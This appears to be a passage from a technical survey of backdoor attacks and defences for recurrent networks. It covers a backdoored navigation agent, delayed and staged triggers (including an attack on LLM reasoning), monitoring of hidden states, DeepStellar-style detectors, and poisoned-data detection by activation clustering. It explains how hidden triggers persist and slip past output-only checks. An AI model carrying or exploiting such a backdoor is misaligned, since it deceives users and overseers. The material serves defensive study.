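Success in the last column means reaching the attacker's destination. Yang and colleagues suggest that the figure for the smallest grid may be low because the journey was so short that the cell states had not yet settled when the trigger appeared.

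### Brief spikes and lasting shifts

To see where the agent kept the information, Yang and colleagues recorded the hidden and cell states of both agents on 27-by-27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. They did 350 runs, with the holes in different places each time, and compared the states when the trigger appeared at step 12 with the states when it never appeared. The units responded in three ways:

- **Brief spike:** the value jumped when the trigger appeared and soon returned to its normal range.
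- **No response:** the value did not change noticeably.
- **Lasting shift:** the value left its normal range and stayed outside it for a long time.

In both agents, some units spiked briefly in response to the patch and others did not respond. The spikes in the clean agent are unsurprising, since the patch was unfamiliar and changing the input changes what any network computes. Only the backdoored agent had units with a lasting shift.

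In this comparison, a lasting difference in the backdoored agent's states could be a result of its new route instead of the cause. After step 12 the agent turns towards the top left and passes different squares and holes than it would without the trigger, so its states would differ even if it had retained nothing about the patch. The clean agent heads for the top right with or without the trigger, so its later observations barely change.

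A second test answers much of this objection. While the agent was moving, Yang and colleagues manually changed the values of some of the units that had shown lasting shifts. The agent still avoided holes as well as before, but it switched destination, either from the user's goal to the attacker's or the reverse. If the units had merely reflected the agent's position, changing them would more likely have confused its navigation than given it a different goal. Yang and colleagues observed something similar in other backdoored agents, and they suspect that an LSTM stores this kind of long-term information in very few cells. The intervention is strong evidence that these units can control the goal, but Yang and colleagues report no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the units do so.

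The comparison would be cleaner in a text classifier, because the network's computation does not affect which words come after the trigger. Any later difference between the two traces must therefore come from the trigger. Yang and colleagues expect the same threat in text, audio and video but did not test it there. A lasting shift may also be less necessary in a text classifier, because a brief one is enough when the trigger comes near the end of a review.

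### Activation by accident

In the table, the backdoored agent scored 0% on the empty 23-by-23 grid, going to the attacker's destination every time even though no trigger was present. Without holes, all 1,000 trials are identical, so this is one failure repeated 1,000 times. The units that held the goal drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30, as if the trigger had appeared. Yang and colleagues also found the reverse case, in which the agent had seen the trigger, but the activation of one of these units dropped suddenly at about step 20 and the agent did not reach the attacker's destination.

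The gates are the suspected cause of the accidents. An input gate that suddenly opens fully can overwrite the stored goal with a new value, and a forget gate that suddenly drops can erase it. Most of the accidents happened in surroundings very unlike those in training. The agent had trained on smaller grids with holes, and a long walk across empty squares may have produced a sequence of states that training had never corrected.

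Accidents probably also explain much of the agent's poor performance on the largest grid in the table, where it reached the user's destination in only 79.5% of trials without the trigger. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 99.6% of trials, so it could cross a grid of that size.

This is a problem for the attacker, because a user who tests the agent in enough unfamiliar settings may notice the odd behaviour. More varied training can reduce these accidental activations, and so can a large penalty for acting on the backdoor without a trigger. But Yang and colleagues expect the penalty to make the agent miss some real triggers.

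The accidents also make backdoors harder to distinguish from adversarial examples. A sequence of ordinary observations can flip the stored goal without the trigger, and Yang and colleagues suggest treating such sequences as adversarial examples aimed at the network's long-term memory. They think similar sequences exist for networks that nobody has tampered with, provided the task requires long memory.

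As a defence, they propose monitoring the agent's internal states while it runs, and either alerting the user or resetting a state if it moves towards an abnormal range. Other researchers have since used normal ranges to monitor classifiers. The accidental activations suggest that such a monitor could be useful even without an attacker, because the agent on the empty grid was pursuing the wrong goal whatever the cause.

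But Yang and colleagues warn that a lasting shift is not enough to prove a backdoor. A clean agent that gets stuck may have to make a long U-turn, and its state would need to store for many steps the fact that it was going back. They saw no lasting shifts in their clean agents, but they expect some unusual arrangements of holes to produce them. A monitor that reset the state in such a case would erase the agent's memory of the U-turn. They also suggest examining the weights, since backdoored agents seemed to use more cells for storage, but they did not develop this into a detector.

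### How long the effect can last

Later attacks on agents give a rough idea of how long this memory lasts. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trained LSTM agents to play simulated two-player games, such as sumo wrestling. The trigger was an opponent that stood still. They chose LSTMs because these can remember a brief trigger, but said the memory fades gradually and lasts hundreds of steps at most. They therefore trained the victim to lose quickly once triggered, and most games ended within 60 to 70 steps. The victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37%.

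Recurrence makes this kind of persistence possible but does not guarantee it. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated robots that choose actions by predicting what will happen next. The trigger was a coloured ball, visible for about a sixth of each run. Two kinds of agent with a recurrent state often kept taking the attacker's action after the ball disappeared. A third kind, which plans from a short window of recent observations, largely returned to normal. On one task, its performance fell by about 18% when the ball appeared briefly, but by 99.8% when the ball stayed in view.

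Part of this difference may come from training, because the attackers also trained the recurrent agents to keep up the triggered behavior over more steps. When Huang and colleagues trained a recurrent agent on the same task without the reward for persistence, it still responded while the trigger was visible, but mostly stopped once the trigger was gone. Pruning 5% of the agent's internal features and retraining it on clean data also damaged its record of the trigger more than its immediate response. The effect faded much sooner after the trigger disappeared, but the agent's response to a visible trigger barely changed.

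### Triggers with a delayed effect

In all these attacks, the behaviour changes as soon as the trigger appears, even if the change then lasts. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the change can also be delayed. They compared the trigger to a virus with an incubation period, where the agent behaves normally until it has to make a critical decision. Until then, a recurrent network would keep a record of the trigger in its states without any effect on the output, so anyone watching only the output would find it very hard to connect the eventual failure to the trigger.

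Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, extended the delay across many separate inputs. They built text classifiers whose backdoor activates only after the classifier has received the trigger a set number of times. The attack almost never worked before that point, and afterwards it succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. A buyer who happened to test the right trigger early would see a normal answer. The delay could also let an attacker use common words as triggers, which would expose an ordinary backdoor at once, though the main experiments used rare words.

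The delay comes from a separate counter that the attackers attached to the classifier, not from recurrent memory, since the classifier was BERT, a Transformer. An ordinary recurrent classifier could not keep a count across texts in its hidden state, because it resets that state before each new text. A recurrent system that runs continuously, such as one monitoring network traffic or a sensor, might be able to if it never resets its state, but Ding and colleagues did not test one. They acknowledge that careful manual inspection of the model could reveal the added component.

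The change can also come in stages. In the attack on large language models described in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), the model's reasoning first becomes incomplete and then wrong while its final answers are still correct. The answers fail later, so checking them alone would miss the early stages. In this attack too, a separate component counts the triggers.

Ding and colleagues argue that defenders need monitors with their own memory that track a model's internal representations and behaviour over long series of inputs. A detector that judges each input separately could miss a slow drift, and there may be nothing abnormal for it to detect until the count reaches its threshold.

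## Detecting adversarial inputs from the path of hidden states

In the one-unit network described earlier, a tampered sequence and a clearly positive one end in the same hidden state but reach it at different speeds. A detector that records the whole trace of hidden states can use this difference. DeepStellar, which Du and colleagues built in 2019 for recurrent networks, turns each trace into a path across a map of the network's states. It then measures how much a new input's path overlaps with the paths of trusted inputs that produced the same output.

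### Drawing the map

Hidden states almost never repeat exactly, because each one consists of hundreds or thousands of real numbers. Even two recordings of one sentence by the same speaker would probably have no state in common after the start. DeepStellar therefore groups nearby states together before comparing anything. It builds the map in four steps:

1. Record the network's trace for every training input.
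2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the stored states vary most, and keep only each state's position along the first $k$ directions. A state of 4,096 numbers shrinks to two, three or six.
3. Cut each of these directions into $m$ equal intervals between the lowest and highest values that occurred in training. This divides the space into $m^k$ cells, and all the hidden states in one cell count as the same abstract state.
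4. Count how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell, or stays in the same one.

For example, if states range from −1 to 1 along the first direction and $m$ is 5, each interval is 0.4 wide, and a state at 0.3 falls in the fourth. With three directions there are 125 cells, and the states from one speech recogniser's training data fell in just over 100 of them.

The counts then give the probability of each move:

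$$P(a \to b) = \frac{\text{number of moves from } a \text{ to } b}{\text{number of all moves out of } a}$$

If the training data produced 200 moves out of cell 7, and 50 of them ended in cell 8, the probability of that move is 0.25. Together, these probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

This is a considerable simplification, because the network's real next state depends on the next input and the exact values of the current state, and the cell number preserves neither. Principal component analysis also keeps only the directions in which the states vary most, which may not be the ones that decide the class. If an attack shifts the hidden state only in a dropped direction, the path on the map stays the same.

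### Comparing two paths

Let $S_x$ be the set of cells that input $x$ passes through, and $M_x$ the set of moves it makes between them. Du and colleagues define one similarity for states (STSim) and one for moves, or transitions (TTSim):

$$\text{STSim}(x, y) = \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|} \qquad \text{TTSim}(x, y) = \frac{|M_x \cap M_y|}{|M_x \cup M_y|}$$

Each is the number of items in both paths divided by the number in at least one of them. A value of 0 means the paths share no items, and 1 means they contain the same items.

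Suppose one input takes the path 1-2-3-4 and another takes 1-2-3-5. Together they visit five cells and share three, so the state similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. They make four different moves (1-2, 2-3, 3-4 and 3-5) and share the first two, so the move similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

The one-unit network happens to give the same two values when we divide the range from −1 to 1 into ten cells and follow both sequences for 12 steps. The tampered sequence passes through all five cells between 0 and 1, while the clear sequence starts in the third of these, so they share three of five cells. If each stay in a cell counts as a move, they share four of eight moves.

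Du and colleagues give a real example with two spoken sentences, "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature". On a map with three directions and five intervals, the sentences had a state similarity of 0.71 and a move similarity of 0.64, and their traces differed mainly towards the end.

State similarity ignores the order of the cells. The paths 1-2-3-4 and 4-3-2-1 have a state similarity of 1, although they share no moves. Neither measure accounts for how long the network stays in a cell or uses the probabilities in the Markov chain. Du and colleagues use those probabilities only to measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises the network.

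### Finding trusted inputs to compare with

A defender doesn't have the clean version of an attacked input, so DeepStellar compares the input with reference samples that produce the same output. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 7 until the network classifies it as a 3. The method assumes that this image's trace will overlap less with the traces of real 3s than an unaltered 3's trace would.

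Du and colleagues picked 50 training images of each handwritten digit and compared every new image with the 50 that had the predicted label. A speech recogniser has no fixed list of classes, so for speech they used Google's text-to-speech service to convert the recogniser's transcript back into sound, and used that sound as the reference. If an attacker has altered a remark about the weather so that the network transcribes it as "open the door", the reference is a synthetic voice saying "open the door".

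The detector averages the similarities between the input and its references, then passes the average to a linear classifier, which Du and colleagues trained on both harmless and adversarial inputs. Because the classifier receives only one number, it is equivalent to a threshold on that number. A defender therefore needs examples of attacks to set the threshold, and the best threshold for one attack may not suit another.

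In the speech version, the reference is only as long as the transcript requires, which may be much shorter than the recording. If the attacker has turned a long sentence into a short command, the recording will probably pass through many cells that the reference doesn't, and the similarity will be low even if every hidden state is ordinary. Du and colleagues did not measure how much of the detector's success comes from this difference in length.

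They also defined a harmless clip as one that the network transcribed without any errors, whereas real speech recognisers often get a word or two wrong. The reference then doesn't match the recording, which could easily cause a false alarm.

### Results on speech and digits

Du and colleagues worked with four networks. Two are versions of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that Mozilla released with its weights. The researchers trained the other two, which are small classifiers of handwritten digits.

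| Network | Type | Numbers in each state | Attacks in the detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | Bidirectional LSTM | 4,096 | Clips altered to produce a chosen command |
| DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | LSTM | 2,048 | None |
| Digit LSTM | LSTM | 128 | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool |
| Digit GRU | GRU | 128 | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool |

The speech attacks used 100 clips, each altered in 11 ways to make the network transcribe it as a different command. Producing these 1,100 altered clips took about 12 days on four graphics processors. The attack software was incompatible with DeepSpeech 0.3.0, so there are no detection results for that version.

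The digit classifiers were attacked with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. BIM repeats the FGSM step several times with smaller changes, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the class. Each method produced 9,000 adversarial images. The detector was trained on 70% of the images and tested on the other 30%.

They also tried 13 combinations of $k$ and $m$ with both kinds of similarity. The table gives the AUROC for six of these combinations.

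| Directions, intervals | Speech, states | Speech, moves | Digit LSTM under FGSM, states | Digit LSTM under FGSM, moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 49.78% | 67.67% | 77.97% | 79.80% |
| 2, 20 | 80.90% | 81.24% | 83.37% | 84.71% |
| 2, 80 | 70.25% | 50.00% | 90.54% | 96.55% |
| 3, 10 | 89.26% | 85.19% | 90.05% | 89.74% |
| 3, 80 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 96.63% | 93.64% |
| 6, 40 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 85.94% | 92.17% |

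State similarity gave the best results, 89.26% for speech and 96.63% for the digit LSTM. The best AUROC for the digit LSTM was 92.97% under BIM and 93.44% under DeepFool. Du and colleagues report a best result of 96.63% for the GRU, the same as for the LSTM.

They describe these figures as accuracies of 89% and 97%, although AUROC and accuracy are normally different measures. They may have calculated the AUROC from the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts rather than from a graded suspicion score. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, as in these tests, an AUROC calculated this way equals the accuracy. This would also explain why eleven of the 26 speech results are exactly 50.00%, which would be odd for a graded score but is what a classifier gets if it gives every input the same verdict.

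The best figures are probably too optimistic, because Du and colleagues chose them from 26 results for each attack and describe no separate data for selecting the combination. They give no false positive rate. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

Another weakness of the speech test is that the training and test attacks were made from the same 100 audio clips. Du and colleagues trained the detector on attacks that produced eight of the commands and tested it on attacks that produced the other three, so only the commands were new. A test on attacks made from other recordings would show more clearly whether the detector generalizes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the training set for speech was small.

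### The right size for a cell

If the cells are too large, an attacked input passes through the same ones as a harmless input, and if they are too small, even two harmless inputs share almost no cells. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with an earlier version of the map. That version used the same grid, but the probability of each move also depended on the input, which made the model a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain.

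The experiment generated 10,000 variants of 100 speech clips with slight changes, for example in volume or background noise, and compared each variant with its original using the state similarity defined above. With three directions and 10 intervals, which gave 553 abstract states, more than 90% of the variants had a similarity of at least 0.3, and more than 5% had at least 0.9. With a finer map of 100 intervals and 263,106 abstract states, over 85% had a similarity of 0.1 or less. Variants with more transcription errors tended to overlap less with their originals, and this was clearer on finer maps.

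In DeepStellar, the finest speech map had 15.8 million abstract states from 193,284 training clips, about 82 per clip. With so many states, a real recording and a synthetic voice are unlikely to reach the same ones, even if both contain the same sentence. Thirteen of the 26 speech results are within half a percentage point of guessing, most of them on the finer maps. The digit LSTM's results never fell below 72%, possibly because images of the same digit resemble each other more than a recording resembles synthetic speech.

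Choosing the cell size in advance is difficult. Du and colleagues also compared mildly altered speech clips with their originals, and measured how well the similarity of the paths tracked the difference between the transcripts. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, the correlation was strongest with six directions and 10 intervals, at −0.54. It is negative because more similar paths go with smaller differences. A defender who chose the map by this correlation would have had a detector with an AUROC of only 75.82%, well below the 89.26% it reached with three directions.

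### Rare states and moves

Adversarial inputs might also take the network into states that it rarely enters, which would make them detectable. To test this, Du and colleagues started with 100 harmless speech clips and added either 1,100 mildly altered versions of them or the 1,100 adversarial versions. The table shows the share of the cells and moves seen in training that each collection reached.

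| Directions, intervals | What is counted | Original clips | With mildly altered clips | With adversarial clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | Cells | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3, 10 | Moves | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6, 10 | Cells | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6, 10 | Moves | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6, 20 | Cells | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 6, 20 | Moves | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With six directions and 10 intervals, the adversarial clips increased the number of cells reached by 158%, compared with 90% for the mild alterations. For moves, the increase was 700% with the adversarial clips and 325% with the mildly altered ones. Du and colleagues also calculated a score that gives more weight to cells that were rare in training. It rose from 0.4% to 0.9% with the adversarial clips and to 0.7% with the mildly altered ones.

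Adversarial speech therefore produces more of the rare states and moves, but mild alterations account for much of the increase. Du and colleagues suggest that the rest may arise because the adversarial clips had more transcription errors. A detector that simply flagged rare states would probably also flag many noisy or hurried recordings.

The adversarial clips reached slightly fewer cells than the mildly altered ones on the map that gave the best speech detection, which used three directions and 10 intervals. The detector's success there probably comes from the mismatch between the recording and its reference. An adversarial clip can pass through common states and still be detected if those states don't normally go with its transcript.

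The adversarial clips also hardly ever left the region that the training data covered. On the two finer maps, they reached at most 0.2% of the unvisited cells within three steps of that region. The digit results are less useful here because they compare 100 original images with a set that also contains 10,000 adversarial ones. A set that much larger would reach more cells anyway.

### Using the map to search for errors

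Before releasing a network, a developer can use the same map to look for inputs that the network misclassifies. Du and colleagues started with 100 correctly classified digits and applied random changes, such as rotation or added noise. Their search recorded every misclassified variant. If a variant was still classified correctly but its path included a new cell or move, the search kept it as a starting point for further changes.

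They compared this with random changes and with DeepTest, a tool that unrolls the recurrent network and looks for inputs that activate new units. Each search ran for six hours, and the table gives the number of different misclassified images, averaged over five runs.

| Search method | Digit LSTM | Digit GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by new cells | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by new moves | 41,614 | 35,228 |
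| Random changes | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest, on the unrolled network | 300 | 244 |

In both networks, the search guided by new cells found nearly 300 times as many errors as DeepTest. Compared with random changes, it found about 39 times as many errors in the LSTM but fewer than four times as many in the GRU. The search guided by new moves covered more of the map but found only about half as many errors as the search guided by new cells. For the LSTM, it reached 96% of the moves seen in training, compared with 53% for the search guided by new cells and 26% for DeepTest.

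The digit images are all the same size, so varying input lengths, one of the usual problems with unrolling, can't explain DeepTest's poor result. Random changes found seven times as many errors as DeepTest in the LSTM and 81 times as many in the GRU, so DeepTest did worse than an unguided search. Du and colleagues do not report how many variants each method processed in six hours, so part of the gap may be due to a difference in speed. They also did not build a detector from the unrolled network, so these results don't show how well one would work.

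### Adding robustness estimates to the map

DeepStellar's map records which abstract states the network passes through, but not how easily a small change to the input would have altered the output. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds this information by storing, for each abstract state and each group of synonyms, the share of word replacements that leave the output unchanged.

One of their examples is the sentence "I really like that movie". Suppose "that" can stay unchanged or be replaced by "the" or "this", each with probability 1/3. If the network's output after this word stays positive for "that" and "this" but becomes negative for "the", the robustness at this point is 2/3.

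Marble also replaces the fixed grid. It starts with one abstract state that contains all the hidden states, and splits any abstract state in which the robustness estimates differ too much. To make a split, a clustering algorithm separates the hidden states into two groups, each with similar estimates, and a classifier then draws a boundary between the groups. The abstract states are therefore smaller where the network's robustness varies, while DeepStellar's grid uses intervals of equal width along a direction.

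To check Marble's robustness estimates, Du and colleagues replaced one word in each text with a random synonym. They chose the word with the lowest estimate, the word with the highest, or a random word. The table shows the share of texts whose predicted class changed.

| Type of text | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Online comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
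| Film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Marble's estimates contain useful information, although most single replacements failed even at the word it rated least robust. Marble was also more accurate than POPQORN, a method that calculates a guaranteed limit on how much change a network can tolerate. Attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time on the words POPQORN rated least robust and 10.0% of the time on those it rated most robust. That comparison covers only 42 news titles, because POPQORN took an average of 52.8 minutes for each and could not finish the others in the time allowed. Marble took 0.03 seconds for a news title and about one second for a film review.

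Du and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a backup procedure whenever the estimated robustness is low. This might catch some attacks, since an input that has only just crossed into the wrong class is probably easy to push back. But it would also flag harmless reviews with mixed opinions. Marble's experiments did not test attack detection.

In Marble's LSTM experiments, between 8% and 45% of the moves in unseen test texts had not occurred in training, so a new move alone may not indicate an attack. The share was highest for news titles and generally grew as the map became more detailed. Marble's moves are more specific than DeepStellar's because they also record the group of synonyms.

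### Replacing the grid with clusters

Later researchers kept the idea of abstract states but defined them by clustering. In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the hidden states as a set of overlapping clouds and assigns each state to its most probable cloud. They abandoned the grid because the number of cells grows as $m^k$, which soon becomes too many for a person to inspect, and because a new input can produce a hidden state outside the grid.

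The second reason makes sense for DeepSeer, a visual tool for developers who want to find out why their network makes mistakes. For a detector, however, a state outside the known range could be valuable evidence. A Gaussian mixture assigns even a very strange state to one of its existing clouds, but it also gives a measure of how improbable the state is. A detector could use that measure as a suspicion score, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

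The maps had only 40 abstract states, and on test data their predictions agreed with the network's 99.88% of the time for toxic comments, 97.04% for insincere questions and 85.59% for news articles in four categories. The figure for toxic comments is less impressive than it looks, because about 92% of the training comments were harmless and a map that always predicted "harmless" might agree with the network most of the time.

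In a study with 28 students, half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Each student had to explain five misclassifications, and the DeepSeer group gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations, compared with 1.9 for the LIME group. Some students noticed that a network had predicted the right class early in a text and switched to a wrong one later, a change visible only in the sequence of states. Wang and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeer helps people recognise attacks.

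In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) used k-means clustering, which assigns each hidden state to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They argue that DeepStellar's grid loses patterns because it ignores how the hidden states are distributed. For an LSTM that recognises eight spoken commands, their version of the grid had 187,660 abstract states, while the clustered map had 25. Counting only abstract states where at least one training clip ended, the grid averaged 1.4 clips per state and the clustered map averaged 256. For 93% of clips, the predicted label was the most common one in the cluster where the clip ended. The grid scored 99% on this measure, but a grid cell where only one clip ended cannot contain conflicting labels.

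Unlike DeepSeer, DeepCover creates a new abstract state when a hidden state is too far from the existing clusters, so it can count how often an input produces such hidden states.

Golshanrad and Faghih used the map to predict whether a network's answer was wrong. They trained a decision tree on six features of each path, including the number of new states and moves, and the probability of the whole path in the Markov chain. Their AUROC measures how well the method separates wrong answers from correct ones, not attacks from harmless inputs.

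| Network and task | With DeepStellar's grid | With DeepCover's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 83% | 92% |
| Simple recurrent network, digits | 79% | 87% |
| GRU, digits | 80% | 90% |
| LSTM, spoken commands | 85% | 92% |
| GRU, spoken commands | 87% | 93% |

The clusters gave better results in all five cases. However, the errors were ordinary ones on inputs that the researchers altered at random, for example by rotating an image or adding noise to a recording, so the results can't be compared with DeepStellar's figures for attacks. The tree also needs a labelled collection of the network's past errors, which Golshanrad and Faghih acknowledge is hard to assemble.

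They also measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The share of training inputs ending in the same cluster that had received the same label as the new input contributed 78%, and the number of such training inputs contributed another 13%. The four features that describe the route (new moves, new states, the average probability of the moves and the probability of the whole path) together contributed less than 9%. For these errors, the trace's final cluster was far more informative than its route. The route may matter more for attacks, which Golshanrad and Faghih did not test.

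## Finding poisoned training samples by clustering activations

DeepStellar checks one input at a time, but a defender who has the training data can also compare the samples within a class. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the "positive" class in a set of film reviews. The network learns to label genuine praise positive because of words such as "wonderful", and poisoned complaints positive because of the trigger. If the activations reflect this difference, the poisoned reviews should form a separate cluster.

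### Activation Clustering step by step

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Bryant Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
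3. Sort the samples by class.
4. Reduce each activation vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the values vary independently of each other.
5. Split each class in two with k-means clustering.
6. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The fourth step reduces the number of components because distances between vectors become less informative when the vectors have very many. The exact number kept hardly matters, since 6 and 14 worked about as well as 10.

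The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a class is poisoned. The one that needs the least computation is to compare the groups' sizes, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one splits into a large genuine group and a small poisoned one. A defender can also calculate the silhouette score, which is high when samples lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

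The third way is to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. The new network should mostly give genuine samples their existing label, but it should assign poisoned samples to their true class because it has never learned the trigger.

### Results on images and text

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations distinguished poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes mostly from the network's computation. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs, where the poisoned samples were images of stop signs with a sticker, labeled "speed limit".

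Chen and colleagues tested whether a class that naturally contains several kinds of sample would split along those lines instead of into clean and poisoned samples. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy. They think this is because the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from a 9 within the merged class.

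For text, they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method again reached 100%. But the text classifier was a convolutional network, so this result is weak evidence about LSTMs. The trigger was also a made-up word that always came last, whereas Dai and Chen hid ordinary sentences at random positions.

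The table shows the results of the three checks on three classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The last two columns give the share of the removed group that kept its label after retraining.

| Class | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Kept label, poisoned | Kept label, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 5% | 100% |
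| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0% | 75% |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1% | 100% |

Retraining showed clearly in every case whether a class was poisoned. The silhouette score was useless for the warning signs. The size check leaves little margin between clean and poisoned classes, because two of the clean digit classes split 70/30, almost the same as the poisoned warning signs.

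Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can delete them and retrain from scratch, but it is faster to correct the labels and continue training. On the digits, this took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Chen and colleagues also suggest having a person check a suspicious group first, for example by looking at the average of its images.

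### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every sample a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activation vector of sample $i$, and $\hat{R}$ the average of these vectors over the class. The method subtracts the average from every vector and finds the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, along which the results vary most. (In matrix terms, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred activation vectors.) The score of sample $i$ is

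$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

As training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, the poisoned samples should move away from the genuine ones. If the gap between the two groups grows large enough, it becomes the main source of variation in the class. The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains from scratch.

Ten samples with two activation values each are enough to show the calculation. Eight are genuine, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two are poisoned, both at (3, 4). The average is (0.6, 0.8). The direction of greatest variation happens to have the same coordinates, because the genuine samples vary equally in all directions around zero and only the poisoned pair stretches the cloud. Subtracting the average from a poisoned sample leaves (2.4, 3.2), and the score is

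$$(2.4 \times 0.6 + 3.2 \times 0.8)^2 = 4^2 = 16$$

The genuine samples at (0, −1) score 3.24, and the rest score less.

The defender sets an upper limit ε on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes the top 1.5ε samples. Here ε is 2, so it removes three samples: the two poisoned ones and one of the genuine ones at (0, −1). The method will leave in some of the poisoned samples if ε is too low and throw away good data if it is too high.

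The method removes some genuine data by design. Tran and colleagues used small colour photographs, 5,000 per class. With 250 poisoned images added to one class, the method removes 375 images from that class, at least 125 of them genuine. Unless the defender knows which class is the target, the algorithm as written removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* criticises the method for needing both the poisoned fraction and the target class.

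In most runs on photographs, a single round removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst run with the main network, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. These networks were also feed-forward.

### Why small amounts of poison are harder to find

Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the groups if the squared distance between the two group averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart with 10% poison, and about 17σ apart with 2%. The method may work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues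 did not try to find the best constant.

K-means has a similar weakness, because it chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances from samples to the centres of their groups. Suppose the genuine reviews in a class fall into two equal camps, short and long, each at distance 1 from their common centre, and the poisoned reviews lie at distance $d$ in another direction. Isolating the poison beats separating short from long only if $d$ is greater than roughly $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. That is about 3 for 10% poison, 7 for 2% and 32 for 0.1%. (Independent component analysis rescales the data first, so the real thresholds will differ.)

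Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% to 33% of a class. Dai and Chen's attack on an LSTM needed only 100 poisoned reviews, about 2% of the positive class if half of the training reviews were positive.

Activation Clustering has failed in experiments with very little poisoned data. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), an attack on malware classifiers poisoned only 0.1% of the harmless programs, and their activations were not separate enough for the method to find them. The size check instead flagged the malware class, which contained no poison. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti et al. (2019) found that the method failed on a backdoored game-playing agent, which they also attribute to the tiny number of poisoned samples.

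### Which activations of a recurrent network to use

Both methods need one vector per input, so with a recurrent network the defender has to decide how to get one from the whole trace.

Clustering the last hidden states can fail to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The last hidden state is the obvious choice because it has the same length for every input, and if the network computes the class from it, a trigger that changes the class must also change this state. But training only requires the state to produce the labeled class, so a triggered complaint and genuine praise can end in nearly the same state, as the tampered and clear sequences did in the one-unit network.

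Averaging over all the steps includes the earlier states but dilutes them. If a trigger shifts one component by 1 for 5 steps of a 200-word review, the average moves by only 0.025, compared with 0.5 if the shift lasts from halfway through to the end. The size of the effect therefore depends on where the trigger is, which tends to spread out the poisoned samples. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) averages the last hidden layer of a code-writing language model in this way. It cuts long files into chunks and keeps the highest chunk score, which should limit the dilution.

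The defender can also join the whole trace into one long vector, which for a 71-word review and 128 units has 9,088 components. This keeps every activation, but makes comparisons depend too much on word position. A trigger at word 10 and the same trigger at word 50 change different components, so two poisoned reviews may look no more alike than any other two. Reviews of different lengths also have to be padded or cut. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) clustered vectors of this kind from CodeBERT, a Transformer, and in one setting only 0.3% of the smaller group was poisoned. The attack was designed to be hard to detect, so it is unclear how much the choice of vector contributed to this poor result.

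A compromise is to score each step separately and keep the highest score. A brief spike then counts in full wherever it occurs, but a long harmless text is also more likely to get a high score by chance.
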